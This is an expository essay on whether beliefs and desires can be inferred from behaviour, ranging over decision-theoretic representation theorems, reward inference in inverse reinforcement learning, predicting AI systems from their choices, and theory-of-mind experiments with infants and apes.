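Two observers can agree about everything a person does and would choose, and still disagree about what the person believes. If a man leaves his umbrella by the door, offering him more choices might show whether he expects rain. But in some cases no further choice would settle the disagreement, because two theories of how beliefs and desires lead to action predict the same choice in every situation.

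### What a representation theorem proves

Decision theorists treat belief as a matter of degree. A man who believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain is somewhat more confident of rain than of dry weather. Decision theorists use utility to measure how much he wants an outcome. According to the standard decision rule, people choose the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the person's degree of belief that it will happen.

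In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to infer a person's beliefs and utilities from their choices. He described an option as an act, which assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. A bet on rain, for example, assigns a prize to rain and nothing to dry weather. Savage listed conditions on a person's preferences among acts. One is that somebody who prefers *f* to *g* and *g* to *h* must also prefer *f* to *h*. Another is, roughly, that replacing an outcome with a better one must not make an act worse.

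Savage proved that if a person's preferences meet all his conditions, there is exactly one probability function *p*, together with a utility function *u*, that represents them. With a finite number of states *s*, this means that for any two acts:

> the person likes *f* at least as much as *g* if and only if Σ p(s)u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s)u(g(s))

The utilities are fixed except for the choice of zero point and unit, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Philosophers call this kind of result a representation theorem.

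Philosophers have often taken representation theorems to explain what degrees of belief and utilities are, as Meacham and Weisberg (2011) note in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*. An observer who knew enough of someone's preferences could use the theorem to infer that person's beliefs, but only by assuming that the person maximises expected utility and that each outcome has the same utility in every state. If either assumption is dropped, other probability functions fit the preferences just as well as *p*.

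### Money that is worth more in the rain

Suppose a man prefers a bet that pays £10 if it rains tomorrow to one that pays £10 if it stays dry. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that offering such bets is a standard way to find out which of two things a person thinks more likely. After offering him many more bets, one observer, Nina, concludes that he is 0.6 confident of rain and that £10 is worth 10 units to him whatever the weather. Another observer, Tom, thinks the man is only 0.3 confident of rain but values money more on a wet day because he will need a taxi.

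| Observer | State | Degree of belief | Value of £10 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nina** | rain | 0.6 | 10 | 6 |
| | dry | 0.4 | 10 | 4 |
| **Tom** | rain | 0.3 | 20 | 6 |
| | dry | 0.7 | about 5.71 | 4 |

Both theories predict that he will bet on rain, and they make the same prediction about every other bet on the weather, whatever the prizes. Tom halves Nina's probability of rain but doubles her value for every outcome in the rain, so the two changes cancel. For dry weather, Tom raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.7 but multiplies her values by 4/7, which cancels the increase.

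Edward Elliott's draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives the general recipe. Take any other probability function *c* that gives some probability to every state that *p* does. Then let the value of an outcome *x* in a state *s* be:

> v(x, s) = [p(s) / c(s)] × u(x)

Multiplying this by c(s) gives p(s)u(x), as before. Tom could therefore have put the man's confidence in rain at 0.01 or 0.99. Watching how the man's bets change as he learns more would not help Tom choose between the theories either. If the man rules out some states, he will ignore their products, but the remaining products stay in the same proportions on both theories.

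Some effects of the weather on what he wants would show in his choices. If he prefers soup to ice cream when it rains and ice cream to soup when it is dry, he will choose an option that gives him soup if it rains and ice cream if it is dry over a guarantee of either one. Elliott points out that such preferences break Savage's conditions. But if everything matters more to him when it rains, his preferences never reverse, and he makes the same choices as a man who is more confident of rain.

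Nina might reply that Tom has described the outcomes badly. "£10 when he needs a taxi" and "£10 when he doesn't" are different outcomes, and each could have a fixed utility. This is a sensible description of what the man wants, but Savage's method needs the same outcome to be possible in different states. If an outcome can occur only in the rain, the man's choices reveal only the product of its utility and his confidence that it will rain. Nina could instead assume that money is worth the same to him in any weather, which would give her 0.6, but his bets do not support that assumption about his mind.

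Nina can use other evidence, though. If the man has just read a forecast that gives a 60 per cent chance of rain, the principle of charity supports her theory. She could also ask him how likely he thinks rain is, or watch whether a wet morning surprises him. Schwitzgebel would count that surprise as part of the man's belief. The disagreement also has practical consequences. If the chance of rain really is 60 per cent, only Tom's theory implies that the man is misinformed and that a friend could correct him.

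### Changing the decision rule

In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), the philosopher Lyle Zynda kept the same utilities but changed the decision rule. He replaced each probability *p* with *b* = 9*p* + 1, so that degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. The man's confidence of rain becomes 6.4 and his confidence of dry weather 4.6. These add up to 11, but his confidence that it will either rain or stay dry is 10, so *b* does not obey the laws of probability.

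To keep the man's preferences the same, the new rule multiplies each outcome's utility by his degree of belief in it, then subtracts the utility before adding up. If winning is worth 10 and losing 0, the bet on rain scores 6.4 × 10 − 10 = 54 and the bet on dry weather scores 4.6 × 10 − 10 = 36, nine times the old totals of 6 and 4. Every act scores nine times its old total, because *bu* − *u* = 9*pu*, so the order of his preferences never changes. Zynda concluded that a person's preferences show that their degrees of belief are probabilities only if one simply assumes that the person maximises expected utility.

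Zynda's example probably doesn't describe two different minds. Elliott compares it with ways of measuring length. People could use a scale on which the length of two rods laid end to end is the product of their lengths instead of the sum. Hooke's law, which relates the stretch of a spring to the force on it, would need a new formula, but the springs would be the same. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* similarly treats the 0 to 1 range for degrees of belief as a convention, since it is hard to say what would be wrong with believing something to degree 7 until someone explains what that means.

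Alan Hájek objected that 9*p* + 1 breaks the laws of probability, which are defined for a particular scale. Elliott answers that those laws apply to numbers, while degrees of belief are states of a person, and more than one set of numbers may describe those states accurately. Elliott's answer seems right, and it makes Zynda's example less damaging than it first appears.

However, changing the decision rule can also make a real difference to the theory of mind. Some theories of choice allow people to give a probability more or less weight than expected utility would. Suppose the man is 0.7 confident of rain and 0.3 confident of dry weather, but gives these the weights 0.6 and 0.4 when he chooses between bets. He will bet on the weather exactly as if he were 0.6 confident of rain and maximised expected utility. Elliott argues that, on the most natural reading, theories that differ in this way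 describe different people, because one has an attitude to risk that the other lacks. Bets on a wide enough range of other events could rule out this alternative if the observer assumed that the man's degrees of belief were probabilities, but that is another assumption about his mind.

Zynda suggested that a realist about degrees of belief might treat as real only what all the equivalent representations share, which he thought would be a person's ranking of things by likelihood. But Tom and Nina disagree even about that ranking, because Tom thinks the man considers dry weather more likely than rain. If every theory that preserved the man's preferences counted as equivalent, we could not tell from his preferences whether he thought rain more likely than not.

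Some philosophers accept this. Elliott calls them constructivists, because they take preferences to be basic and treat probabilities as a way to describe patterns in them. On their view, Nina and Tom have described the same man in two ways and have nothing left to disagree about. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek's *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007) gives a counterexample, a Zen monk who has lost all preferences but still thinks some things more likely than others. Like Strawson's weather watchers, he has beliefs that no choice reveals. A constructivist could reply that the monk's beliefs are those he would act on if he wanted anything. But he might want many different things, and Tom's method would yield a different set of beliefs for each.

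Meacham and Weisberg reject basing decision theory on representation theorems. One difficulty is that people's preferences often violate the conditions the theorems require. An observer then has to decide which choices reflect what someone wants and which are mistakes.

### Separating goals from mistakes

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to build programs that infer what people want from what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether such a program could infer a person's goals and mistakes at the same time.

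Armstrong and Mindermann represented what a person wants by a reward function *R*, which gives a number to each action in each situation. A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner covers everything between goals and actions, including biases and errors, so choosing a planner is much like choosing a theory of mind. They assumed that the program observing the person already has the person's whole policy, so it can predict the person perfectly and watching for longer would give it no new information.

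Suppose a man buys a lottery ticket every Friday. The obvious explanation is that he wants to be richer and overestimates small chances. But three odd explanations fit all his behaviour equally well, on Fridays and at other times.

| Planner | Reward function | Why he buys the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| **Indifferent:** produces his actual policy whatever the reward function is | 0 for everything | he would buy it whatever he wanted |
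| **Fully rational:** picks the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever he actually does in each situation, 0 for anything else | on Fridays, buying it is what he most wants to do |
| **Anti-rational:** picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever he actually does in each situation, 0 for anything else | on Fridays, buying it is what he least wants to do |

The indifferent planner ignores its reward function, so it would produce the same policy with any other. The policy alone therefore puts no limit on what the man might want. The obvious explanation also still fits if both halves are reversed, so that he wants to be poorer but his planner treats every goal as its opposite. If −*p* is the planner that does with *R* what *p* would do with −*R*, then giving −*R* to −*p* produces the original policy.

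It is natural to answer that these explanations are absurdly contrived and that a sensible observer would choose the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work. They measured the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Their argument has three steps:

1. Applying a planner to a reward function takes only a short instruction, so no pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself.
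2. A few short instructions are enough to build each of the three odd pairs from the policy. For the fully rational pair, the reward function needs only the instruction "give 1 if the action is the one in the policy, and otherwise 0".
3. The odd pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.

A sensible pair probably needs a longer program, because it must record how large each bias is. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair for those people would have to separate how much of each price came from liking the product and how much came from the irrelevant number.

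The weakest part of the argument is the claim that sensible pairs are more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture, since nobody has defined "sensible" precisely. Program length also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language that expresses the sensible pair in a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to languages in which the basic instructions are short. But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity cannot show whether the man wants to be richer or poorer, because the reversed explanation adds only two minus signs and is about as simple as the original. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not help either.

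### Rationality and natural desires

Many philosophers would reject most of these explanations on other grounds. Davidson thought that beliefs and desires are by their nature states that make sense of what people do. If he's right, a man who always does what he thinks will make him richer can't want to be poorer, which rules out the anti-rational and reversed explanations. Davidson's view also rules out the indifferent explanation, because the man's goals would make no difference to what he did.

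But requiring rationality does not rule out the fully rational explanation, on which the man wants to do exactly what he does in every situation and always succeeds. By that standard, this explanation is even better than the obvious one, on which he misjudges his chances.

Lewis saw that rationality alone allows for bizarre desires, so in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) he proposed that the correct interpretation favours natural contents over gerrymandered ones. Wanting to be rich is fairly natural, whereas it is gerrymandered to want to buy a ticket if it is Friday, to brake if the light is red, and so on for every situation in one's life. Naturalness differs from Armstrong and Mindermann's measure of simplicity, because a short program can pick out a very unnatural desire by referring to the policy. Observers need rationality as well as naturalness, because wanting to be poorer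 is as natural as wanting to be richer, and only rationality excludes it.

Together, the two constraints exclude all four odd explanations but leave some everyday disagreements unsettled. The man may think he has a good chance of winning, or he may know the odds and enjoy the suspense. Both explanations give him natural desires. The second makes him more rational, but an observer who always preferred the more rational explanation would rarely conclude that anyone had made a mistake.

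Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people do judge each other to be irrational, and often agree on those judgements. Since their theorem applies to people as well as to machines, they infer that human observers share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. These "normative assumptions" go beyond a preference for simplicity, and people cannot have learned them just by observing behaviour. Some may be inborn. A child born expecting other people to want food and avoid pain would usually be right, because they are the same species.

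However, the argument does not show which assumptions are inborn, and some clearly vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, whose subjects disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Agreement also does not prove that people are right, since observers who shared a false assumption would agree too.

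### Fixing one part to learn the other

Researchers who infer goals from behaviour usually start by assuming a planner, a rule for how people act on their goals. They commonly assume that people mostly pick the best option and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Even with a planner assumed, observing one person in one environment does not fully determine their reward function, however much data there is, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026).

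Imagine a woman who walks home from work every day, sometimes through a park. Nina thinks that being home is worth 2 units to her and that the park is worth nothing. Tom agrees about home, but thinks that she also gains 3 units when she enters the park and loses 3 when she leaves. Since every walk ends at home, the gain and the loss always cancel, so Nina and Tom give each route the same total. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a fixed planner, starting point and environment, the only changes to the rewards that leave behaviour the same are those that cancel in this way and those that affect only things that never happen. This leaves far fewer possible theories than Armstrong and Mindermann found when the planner was unknown.

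Whether the remaining uncertainty matters depends on what the observer wants to do. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) treats it as harmless when every reward function that fits the data would serve the observer's purpose equally well. Nina and Tom can both predict the woman's usual walk. But if the park, which used to close at dusk, now stays open all night, Nina expects the woman to go home as before, while Tom expects her to stay, because he thinks she would lose 3 units of reward by leaving and gain only 2 by being home.

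Observing her in the new situation would settle this disagreement. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of work in economics and machine learning, reports that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can fix a reward function up to a constant. But such results assume that people plan, and usually also that their beliefs match the real probabilities. Economists call this second assumption rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust regard it as strong. If the real chance of rain was 60 per cent, assuming rational expectations would rule out Tom's theory of the betting man from the start.

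An observer who knows someone's goals can try to infer their beliefs from their behaviour. Rawat and Rust give the example of tennis players. We can safely assume that they want to win, so their choice of serve is evidence of what they believe about their chances. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recommends a similar approach for inferring goals. Researchers first collect behaviour on tasks where they know what people want, learn how goals show up in behaviour, and then apply what they learned to tasks where the goals are unknown. An earlier study of driving assumed that people did not want to hit obstacles, and used this to estimate how skilled they were.

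This is a practical answer, but somebody must already know the goals in the first set of tasks. It also assumes that people turn goals into actions in much the same way in both sets. Only that assumption rules out a planner that is perfectly rational when researchers know the goal and anti-rational when they don't.

Armstrong and Mindermann make a related point with a poker game. Alice holds a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob has two particular cards, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his manner that she will probably lose. An observer could tell which explanation is right by watching what she does when she knows his cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this test works with a human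 Alice, but only because the observer already assumes a great deal about her, presumably including that seeing his cards would not change what she wanted.

### What behaviour can exclude

Behaviour can rule out many theories of mind even when it doesn't single out one. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how much it can rule out for an AI system. They generously assumed that the system maximises expected utility, that the observer can see what it is maximising, and that the system has accurate beliefs about what its actions do in a familiar environment. They define a system's beliefs as whatever follows from a model of the world that would account for its behaviour, without claiming that the system literally contains such a model.

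Bellot and colleagues give an example in which a system chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the familiar environment, A works for two in five patients and B for three in five. Doctors then consider using the system for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues describe two models that make the same predictions about everything in the familiar environment, including how often each treatment works at each level of blood pressure, but different ones about the new patients.

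| | A works for | B works for | The system would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First model, new patients** | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 | B |
| **Second model, new patients** | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 | A |

The system's past behaviour doesn't show which model it has, but it does limit what the system can believe about the new patients. On any model that fits the behaviour, B's success rate is at most 80 percentage points higher than A's and at most 40 points lower, so an observer who claimed that the system expected A to do better by 50 points would be wrong. With different data, the limits could be narrow enough to rule out one treatment. Observing the system in more environments also narrows them.

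How much an observer can infer from a system's behaviour depends on what they want to know. If the system learns only that something has changed, and not what, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice it might make next. Behaviour puts some limits on how much harm a system believes its decisions cause, but it can never show that the system believes its decisions are unfair, if fairness means that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group.

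These results show that different combinations of beliefs, desires and decision rules can fit the same choices, not that one attribution is as good as another. Changing one part of a combination usually requires changing another. Tom can say that the man is only 0.3 confident of rain if he also says that money is worth three and a half times as much to the man on a wet day as on a dry one. That will be hard to believe if the man works from home and never takes taxis.

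## Could an observer predict as well without a theory of mind?

Nina and Tom give different accounts of the betting man's mind but predict the same bets. An observer who cared only about his bets might wonder whether she needed either account. She could record what he does in each situation and expect him to do the same again, like the flatmate who knows only that the woman opens the fridge at nine. She would then be relying on behaviour rules, which are generalisations that link observable situations directly to observable behaviour without mentioning mental states. Or she could imagine being in the man's position and notice what she feels inclined to do. She would still think of him as believing and wanting things, but she would predict his bets using her own mind instead of a theory about his.

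### Replacing a theory with its predictions

A theorem in logic seems to show that behaviour rules could always do the job. The American logician William Craig published it in 1953, and Ketland explains how it applies to scientific theories. Philosophers of science divided a theory's vocabulary into observational terms, such as "umbrella", and theoretical ones, such as "believes". Suppose someone managed to state folk psychology as a set of exact axioms containing both. Craig's method then gives another set of axioms with all the same observable consequences and no mental words:

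1. A computer derives the consequences of the original theory one after another and deletes every sentence that contains a mental word.
2. The remaining sentences are the theory's predictions about behaviour. One might be "anyone who has recently had a soaking and has dark clouds before his open eyes picks up an umbrella".
3. This list won't yet do as a set of axioms, because there may be no mechanical way to tell whether a given sentence is on it. A sentence that hasn't appeared after a million steps might still appear later.
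4. The computer therefore writes the first sentence once, the second twice with "and" in between, the third three times, and so on. Anyone can now check a supposed axiom by counting the repetitions. If there are seven, they run the original computation until it produces its seventh sentence, and compare.

Repeating a sentence doesn't change what it implies, so the new axioms make the same predictions as the old theory.

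In *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958), Carl Hempel considered what such results mean for theoretical terms in any science. The terms seem unnecessary whether or not they help to connect some observations with others. If they don't help, nobody needs them, and if they do, laws that connect those observations directly could replace them.

Hempel did not accept this conclusion, and Craig's theorem supports it less than it appears to. The new theory normally has infinitely many axioms, each of which is just a prediction repeated some number of times. Craig's method also derives these axioms from the theory they are meant to replace, so an observer would need a theory of mind to find the behaviour rules. The theorem doesn't help to define belief in terms of behaviour either, because the method removes the word "believes" without translating it.

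Hempel also pointed out that scientists use theories for more than deduction. Suppose chemists know that white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, burns the skin and catches fire at 30°C, but have no observable test that guarantees a substance is white phosphorus. All of their statements would be true if there were no white phosphorus, so the only purely observational statements they imply are logical truths, and Craig's method would leave nothing else. But a chemist who finds a lump that smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine and burns her skin has good reason to think it is white phosphorus, and so to keep it away from heat.

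Much of folk psychology works this way. People who expect rain tend to bring in the washing, put on boots and say yes if someone asks whether it will rain. An observer who sees a man bring in his washing and put on boots can expect him to say yes, although neither action strictly implies that he will. A defender of behaviour rules could add a rule that people who do these two things usually say that it will rain. But an observer who had never heard such a person asked would have no reason to adopt that rule unless she already thought about what he believed.

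### Dennett's Martians

An observer could also predict behaviour without mentioning beliefs by knowing enough physics. In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett imagined Martians who can predict everything people do from the movements of particles. They can predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move on the telephone dial and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. But the effect on the market would have been the same if he had placed the order with any of countless other movements, or if someone else had placed it. Dennett said that if the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real pattern.

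It is less obvious that the Martians have missed a prediction. If someone asked what would have happened had the broker sent a letter instead of calling, they could work that out too, and they would get the market right. But they couldn't say what the call and the letter have in common. Hilary Putnam made a related objection to the use of Craig's theorem, that successful prediction isn't the only aim of science. *Craig's Theorem and Scientific Instrumentalism* goes through ten accounts of explanation and argues that, on any of them, a theory produced by Craig's method may explain less than the original.

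For observers with less information, the pattern also helps with prediction. Dennett described a contest between a Martian and a human who both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She asks her husband whether he is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour, and tells him to buy a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating an enormous number of physical interactions, many of them miles away. If the Martian didn't know that people have beliefs and desires, the human's success would look like magic to him.

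### What a state in the middle saves

Most observers are in the human contestant's position, so it matters how much they have to learn. The psychologist Andrew Whiten argued in the 1990s that a creature that reads behaviour well enough may in effect be reading minds, because it treats a mental state as an *intervening variable*, a single state that it places between many observable causes and many observable effects.

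A woman might learn that there is beer in the fridge by seeing it, buying it, hearing about it from her flatmate or feeling the bottles in the dark. Once she knows, she tends to go to the fridge when thirsty, offer beer to guests, say yes if asked whether there is any, leave it off her shopping list and search the kitchen if the shelf is empty. An observer who linked each of these four cues directly to each of the five behaviours would need 4 × 5 = 20 rules, but one who linked each cue to a single state of knowledge, and that state to each behaviour, would need only 4 + 5 = 9.

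The difference grows when desires are included. If there are also three signs that she wants a beer, and each of the five behaviours depends on both what she knows and what she wants, direct rules have to cover 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 combinations. With one state for the knowledge and another for the desire, 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 links are enough. An observer who uses these states can also adapt more easily to something new. If the woman's flatmate sends her a photograph of the bottles, the observer only has to learn that photographs give people knowledge to predict all five behaviours, whereas an observer with direct rules would have to learn a separate rule for each behaviour.

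These numbers assume that every cue has the same effects. If the woman trusts her eyes more than she trusts her flatmate, one state in the middle is too simple. The saving also doesn't show that the state in the middle is mental. Kristin Andrews (2005) discusses a proposal by the psychologist Josep Call, who contrasted apes that respond to separate cues with apes that use abstract categories to organise what they know about others. These categories could be behavioural. An ape might sort its companions by whether they have been facing some food with nothing in the way, which would save as many rules as sorting them by whether they know about the food.

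### The logical problem

The possibility of categories like these has been a problem for animal research since Sarah chose her photographs. In a 2000 experiment, Brian Hare and colleagues let a low-ranking chimpanzee compete for food with a dominant one. Both animals could see one piece of food, but a barrier hid another piece from the dominant animal. The low-ranking chimpanzees tended to go for the hidden piece. They may have understood that the dominant animal couldn't see it, or they may have followed a rule that dominant animals don't go for food with a barrier in front of it.

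The psychologist Daniel Povinelli thought that every experiment of this kind has the same weakness. To test whether an animal attributes a mental state, researchers have to give it an observable sign of that state, such as a face turned towards the food. If the animal can infer from the sign that its rival sees the food, and from this that the rival will take it, it could also predict the taking directly from the sign. In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk (2003) accepted that chimpanzees form concepts of regularities in behaviour, but argued that nothing is gained by supposing that they also think about minds. Philosophers later called this objection the *logical problem*.

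Povinelli's argument resembles Hempel's dilemma, with an animal in place of the scientist. Any predictions an animal makes by thinking about minds could also come from a set of behaviour rules. But an animal has to learn or inherit its rules, and it can't acquire an endless list. Call and Tomasello (2008) accepted that a behaviour rule can explain almost any single experiment. They put more weight on chimpanzees having passed several quite different tests of the same ability, each with an unfamiliar problem. A sceptic can invent another rule for every test, but the chimpanzee would then need many rules to do what it could do with just an understanding of seeing.

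This is a good reason to prefer the simpler explanation, but it has the same limit as Whiten's argument. A chimpanzee with a general notion of a clear line from eye to object could also pass many of the tests with that one idea.

### Blindfolds and barriers

In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a test with no observable sign of whether another person can see. Some subjects try on goggles they can see through, and others try on goggles they can't. Later, they all watch somebody else wear goggles that look the same. Both groups see the same scene, so any difference in what they expect must come from their own experience with the goggles.

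In 2011, Atsushi Senju and colleagues gave a version of this test to 36 infants aged 18 months. For five minutes, an experimenter held a black cloth blindfold between each infant's eyes and various toys. Half the infants had an opaque blindfold, and half had a trick one that looked identical but was easy to see through. The infants then watched a video of a woman sitting behind a panel with two windows, each above a box. A puppet put a toy into the left-hand box, the woman put on a blindfold, and the puppet took the toy away. After she took the blindfold off, the windows lit up, which in earlier scenes had meant she was about to reach through one of them. An eye tracker recorded which window the infants looked at first. The woman should reach for the left-hand box if she hadn't seen the puppet take the toy, but there was no reason to expect her to reach for either box if she had.

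Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, adapted the test for 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Some apes learned at close range that a white cloth barrier was opaque, and others that it was see-through, though the two kinds looked the same from a distance. The apes then watched a video in which Kong, a character in an ape costume, hid an object in one of two boxes in front of a man. After the man hurried behind the barrier, Kong moved the object to the other box and then took it away. The man came back and reached between the boxes for six seconds, while the eye tracker recorded where the apes looked.

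The table shows how many subjects looked first towards the place where someone who had missed the removal would search.

| | Had found it opaque | Had found it see-through |
|---|---|---|
| **Infants (blindfold)** | 14 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| **Apes (barrier)** | 7 of 13 | 6 of 17 |

The infants' first looks differed clearly between the groups, but the apes' did not. Kano and colleagues based their conclusion on how long the apes looked at each box. Apes that had found the barrier opaque looked longer at the box where the man had last seen the object, and apes that had found it see-through had no clear preference. Chance alone would produce a difference this large between the groups about one time in thirty. Seventeen of the 47 apes looked at neither box, so they contributed nothing to the result.

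Heyes suggested that the infants with the trick blindfold might have found it less distracting in the video and so noticed more of what happened to the toy. Kano and colleagues checked for this in the apes and found that both groups paid similar attention to the barrier and to the moving object.

Related tests have given mixed results. According to Kano and colleagues, chimpanzees failed earlier versions in which they had to choose which of two people to beg from, but passed one in which they could steal food from a competitor. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (2024) reports a negative result from a similar experiment with dogs.

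### How far the results hold up

No one seems to have published a direct replication of either the blindfold experiment with infants or the barrier experiment with apes. Kulke and Rakoczy (2017), in *Implicit Theory of Mind*, surveyed published and unpublished attempts to repeat eleven kinds of experiment on spontaneous belief attribution, but the blindfold experiment was not one of the eleven. The apes that had found the barrier opaque did behave as apes had in an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, but that experiment had no see-through barrier for comparison.

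Further evidence about the kind of video that Senju and colleagues used is discouraging. They had adapted it from a 2007 study in which two-year-olds seemed to expect a woman to act on a false belief. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, showed the original videos to 160 two-year-olds. Two of the original researchers, who had also worked on the blindfold study, took part. Of the 49 children who met all the inclusion criteria, only 22 looked first to the side that fitted the woman's false belief.

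The children did no better in an earlier scene, in which the woman knew where the ball was and they only had to expect her to reach for it. Of 90 children, 49 looked to the correct side, about as many as expected by chance. Kampis and colleagues therefore concluded that the videos don't reliably lead children to look where they expect someone to act. This failure doesn't show that toddlers can't attribute beliefs, but it makes the infants' success with the blindfolds harder to trust.

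A much larger study with new videos, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), tested only whether people's eye movements distinguish someone who knows where an object is from someone who doesn't. The 703 adults made this distinction, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not make it as predicted, even though toddlers in pilot studies had looked ahead to where someone was going.

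Even adults' reactions don't always show what they understand. In *Evidence against implicit belief processing in a blindfold task*, Rothmaler, Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues (2023) told adults which of two blindfolds was transparent and checked that they could say what someone wearing each one would see. The adults then watched an object move from one box to the other while a woman wore a blindfold, and pressed a button as soon as they saw where it was. Earlier studies without blindfolds had found that people notice an object in an unexpected place faster if a bystander believes it is there. In two experiments with 234 people in total, the researchers found evidence against any such effect. The adults could obviously work out what the woman believed, so a negative result from eye movements or reaction times may show only that people don't use an ability automatically. The same may be true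 of toddlers and dogs.

Even a perfect replication would not fully solve the logical problem. The experiments count against the simple rule that people look for things where they last faced them with open eyes, because the actor's movements were the same for both groups. But Kano and colleagues concede that the apes might have learned that the barrier blocks the line between eyes and objects, and then applied a rule that agents search for something where they last had an unblocked line to it. Andrews had already argued that a test proposed by Povinelli and Vonk was open to their own objection.

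The rule about lines of sight gives the right predictions without mentioning what anyone sees or believes. But it is no longer much like a list of habits, because an ape that uses it must apply what it learned about a barrier from its own position to someone else's, and remember where the object was when that person's view was blocked. Kano and colleagues also discuss Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill's suggestion that infants and apes track where an agent last encountered an object, which is simpler than tracking beliefs. An observer who could do only this would make wrong predictions when a person knows where an object is but is mistaken about *what* it is. They would expect Joe, who doesn't think Budweiser is beer, to go to his fridge when he wants a beer.

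The experiments are therefore best read as evidence of how much a subject can do in a new situation. They don't yet show that infants or apes attribute beliefs, but the question about everyday prediction doesn't depend on whether they do. An observer with a few good rules about lines of sight can predict where someone will search for a toy, but she will have more difficulty predicting what follows Mrs Gardner's telephone call.

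### Using one's own mind

The infants in the blindfold test may have had neither a behaviour rule nor a theory. An infant who had been unable to see through the cloth might have expected that the woman could not see through it either. According to simulation theory, the rival to theory-theory, this kind of thinking is central to how people understand one another. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed a version in 1986, and Alvin Goldman followed in 1989.

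In Goldman's version, an observer predicts what a man will do by pretending to have his beliefs and desires. She uses her own decision-making system to decide what to do given them, doesn't act on the decision, and expects him to do what she decided. Philosophers call this running the system off-line. If he expects rain and wants to stay dry, she imagines having the same belief and desire, finds that she would take an umbrella, and predicts that he will take one. She needs no generalisation about people and umbrellas, because she is disposed to take an umbrella in those circumstances herself.

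Goldman's favourite example came from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a car to the airport to catch different flights due to leave at the same time. They get stuck in traffic and arrive half an hour late. Mr Crane learns that his flight left on time, and Mr Tees that his was delayed and left only five minutes ago. When Kahneman and Tversky asked people which man would be more upset, 96 per cent said Mr Tees.

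Both men expected to miss their flights and both did, so it isn't obvious which general principle would give this answer. Goldman thought it more likely that people imagine each man's situation and notice which one bothers them more. A theory-theorist can reply that people know a near miss is more annoying than a distant one. The principle is sound, but many people would probably give the right answer before thinking of it.

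Other cases make the theory-theorist's reply less convincing. The psychologist Paul Harris pointed out that English speakers can predict which sentences other English speakers will find ungrammatical. They could do this with a theory of how other people judge sentences, but that theory would have to repeat most of the grammar they already know. It is much easier to read the sentence and see whether it sounds wrong. Heal made a similar argument about reasoning. If an observer wants to know what a colleague will conclude from some evidence, she should think about the evidence herself. Otherwise she would need a theory, which nobody has, of which considerations people find relevant to any question.

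Goldman thought that the observer recognises her own pretended decision by introspection and then ascribes it to the other person. Gordon objected that this made her reason from herself to someone else, when she could instead imagine *being* the other person, with their situation and their interests. On his view, she should imagine being Mr Tees and decide what to do, rather than ask what she herself would do in his place.

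### When people predict one another badly

Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols argued in 1992 that the mistakes people make when predicting others are evidence that they use a theory. If an observer runs her own decision-making to predict somebody else's, she should be right even about quirks she has never heard of, because hers has them too. If she uses a theory instead, her predictions will be wrong wherever the theory is wrong.

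They used an experiment by Ellen Langer, who sold office workers one-dollar tickets in a lottery. Some chose their own ticket and others took the one they were given. When Langer later asked how much they would sell their tickets for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96. People who hear about this experiment are usually surprised by the result. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent chose the pair furthest to the right and only 12 per cent the pair furthest to the left, which few people would predict.

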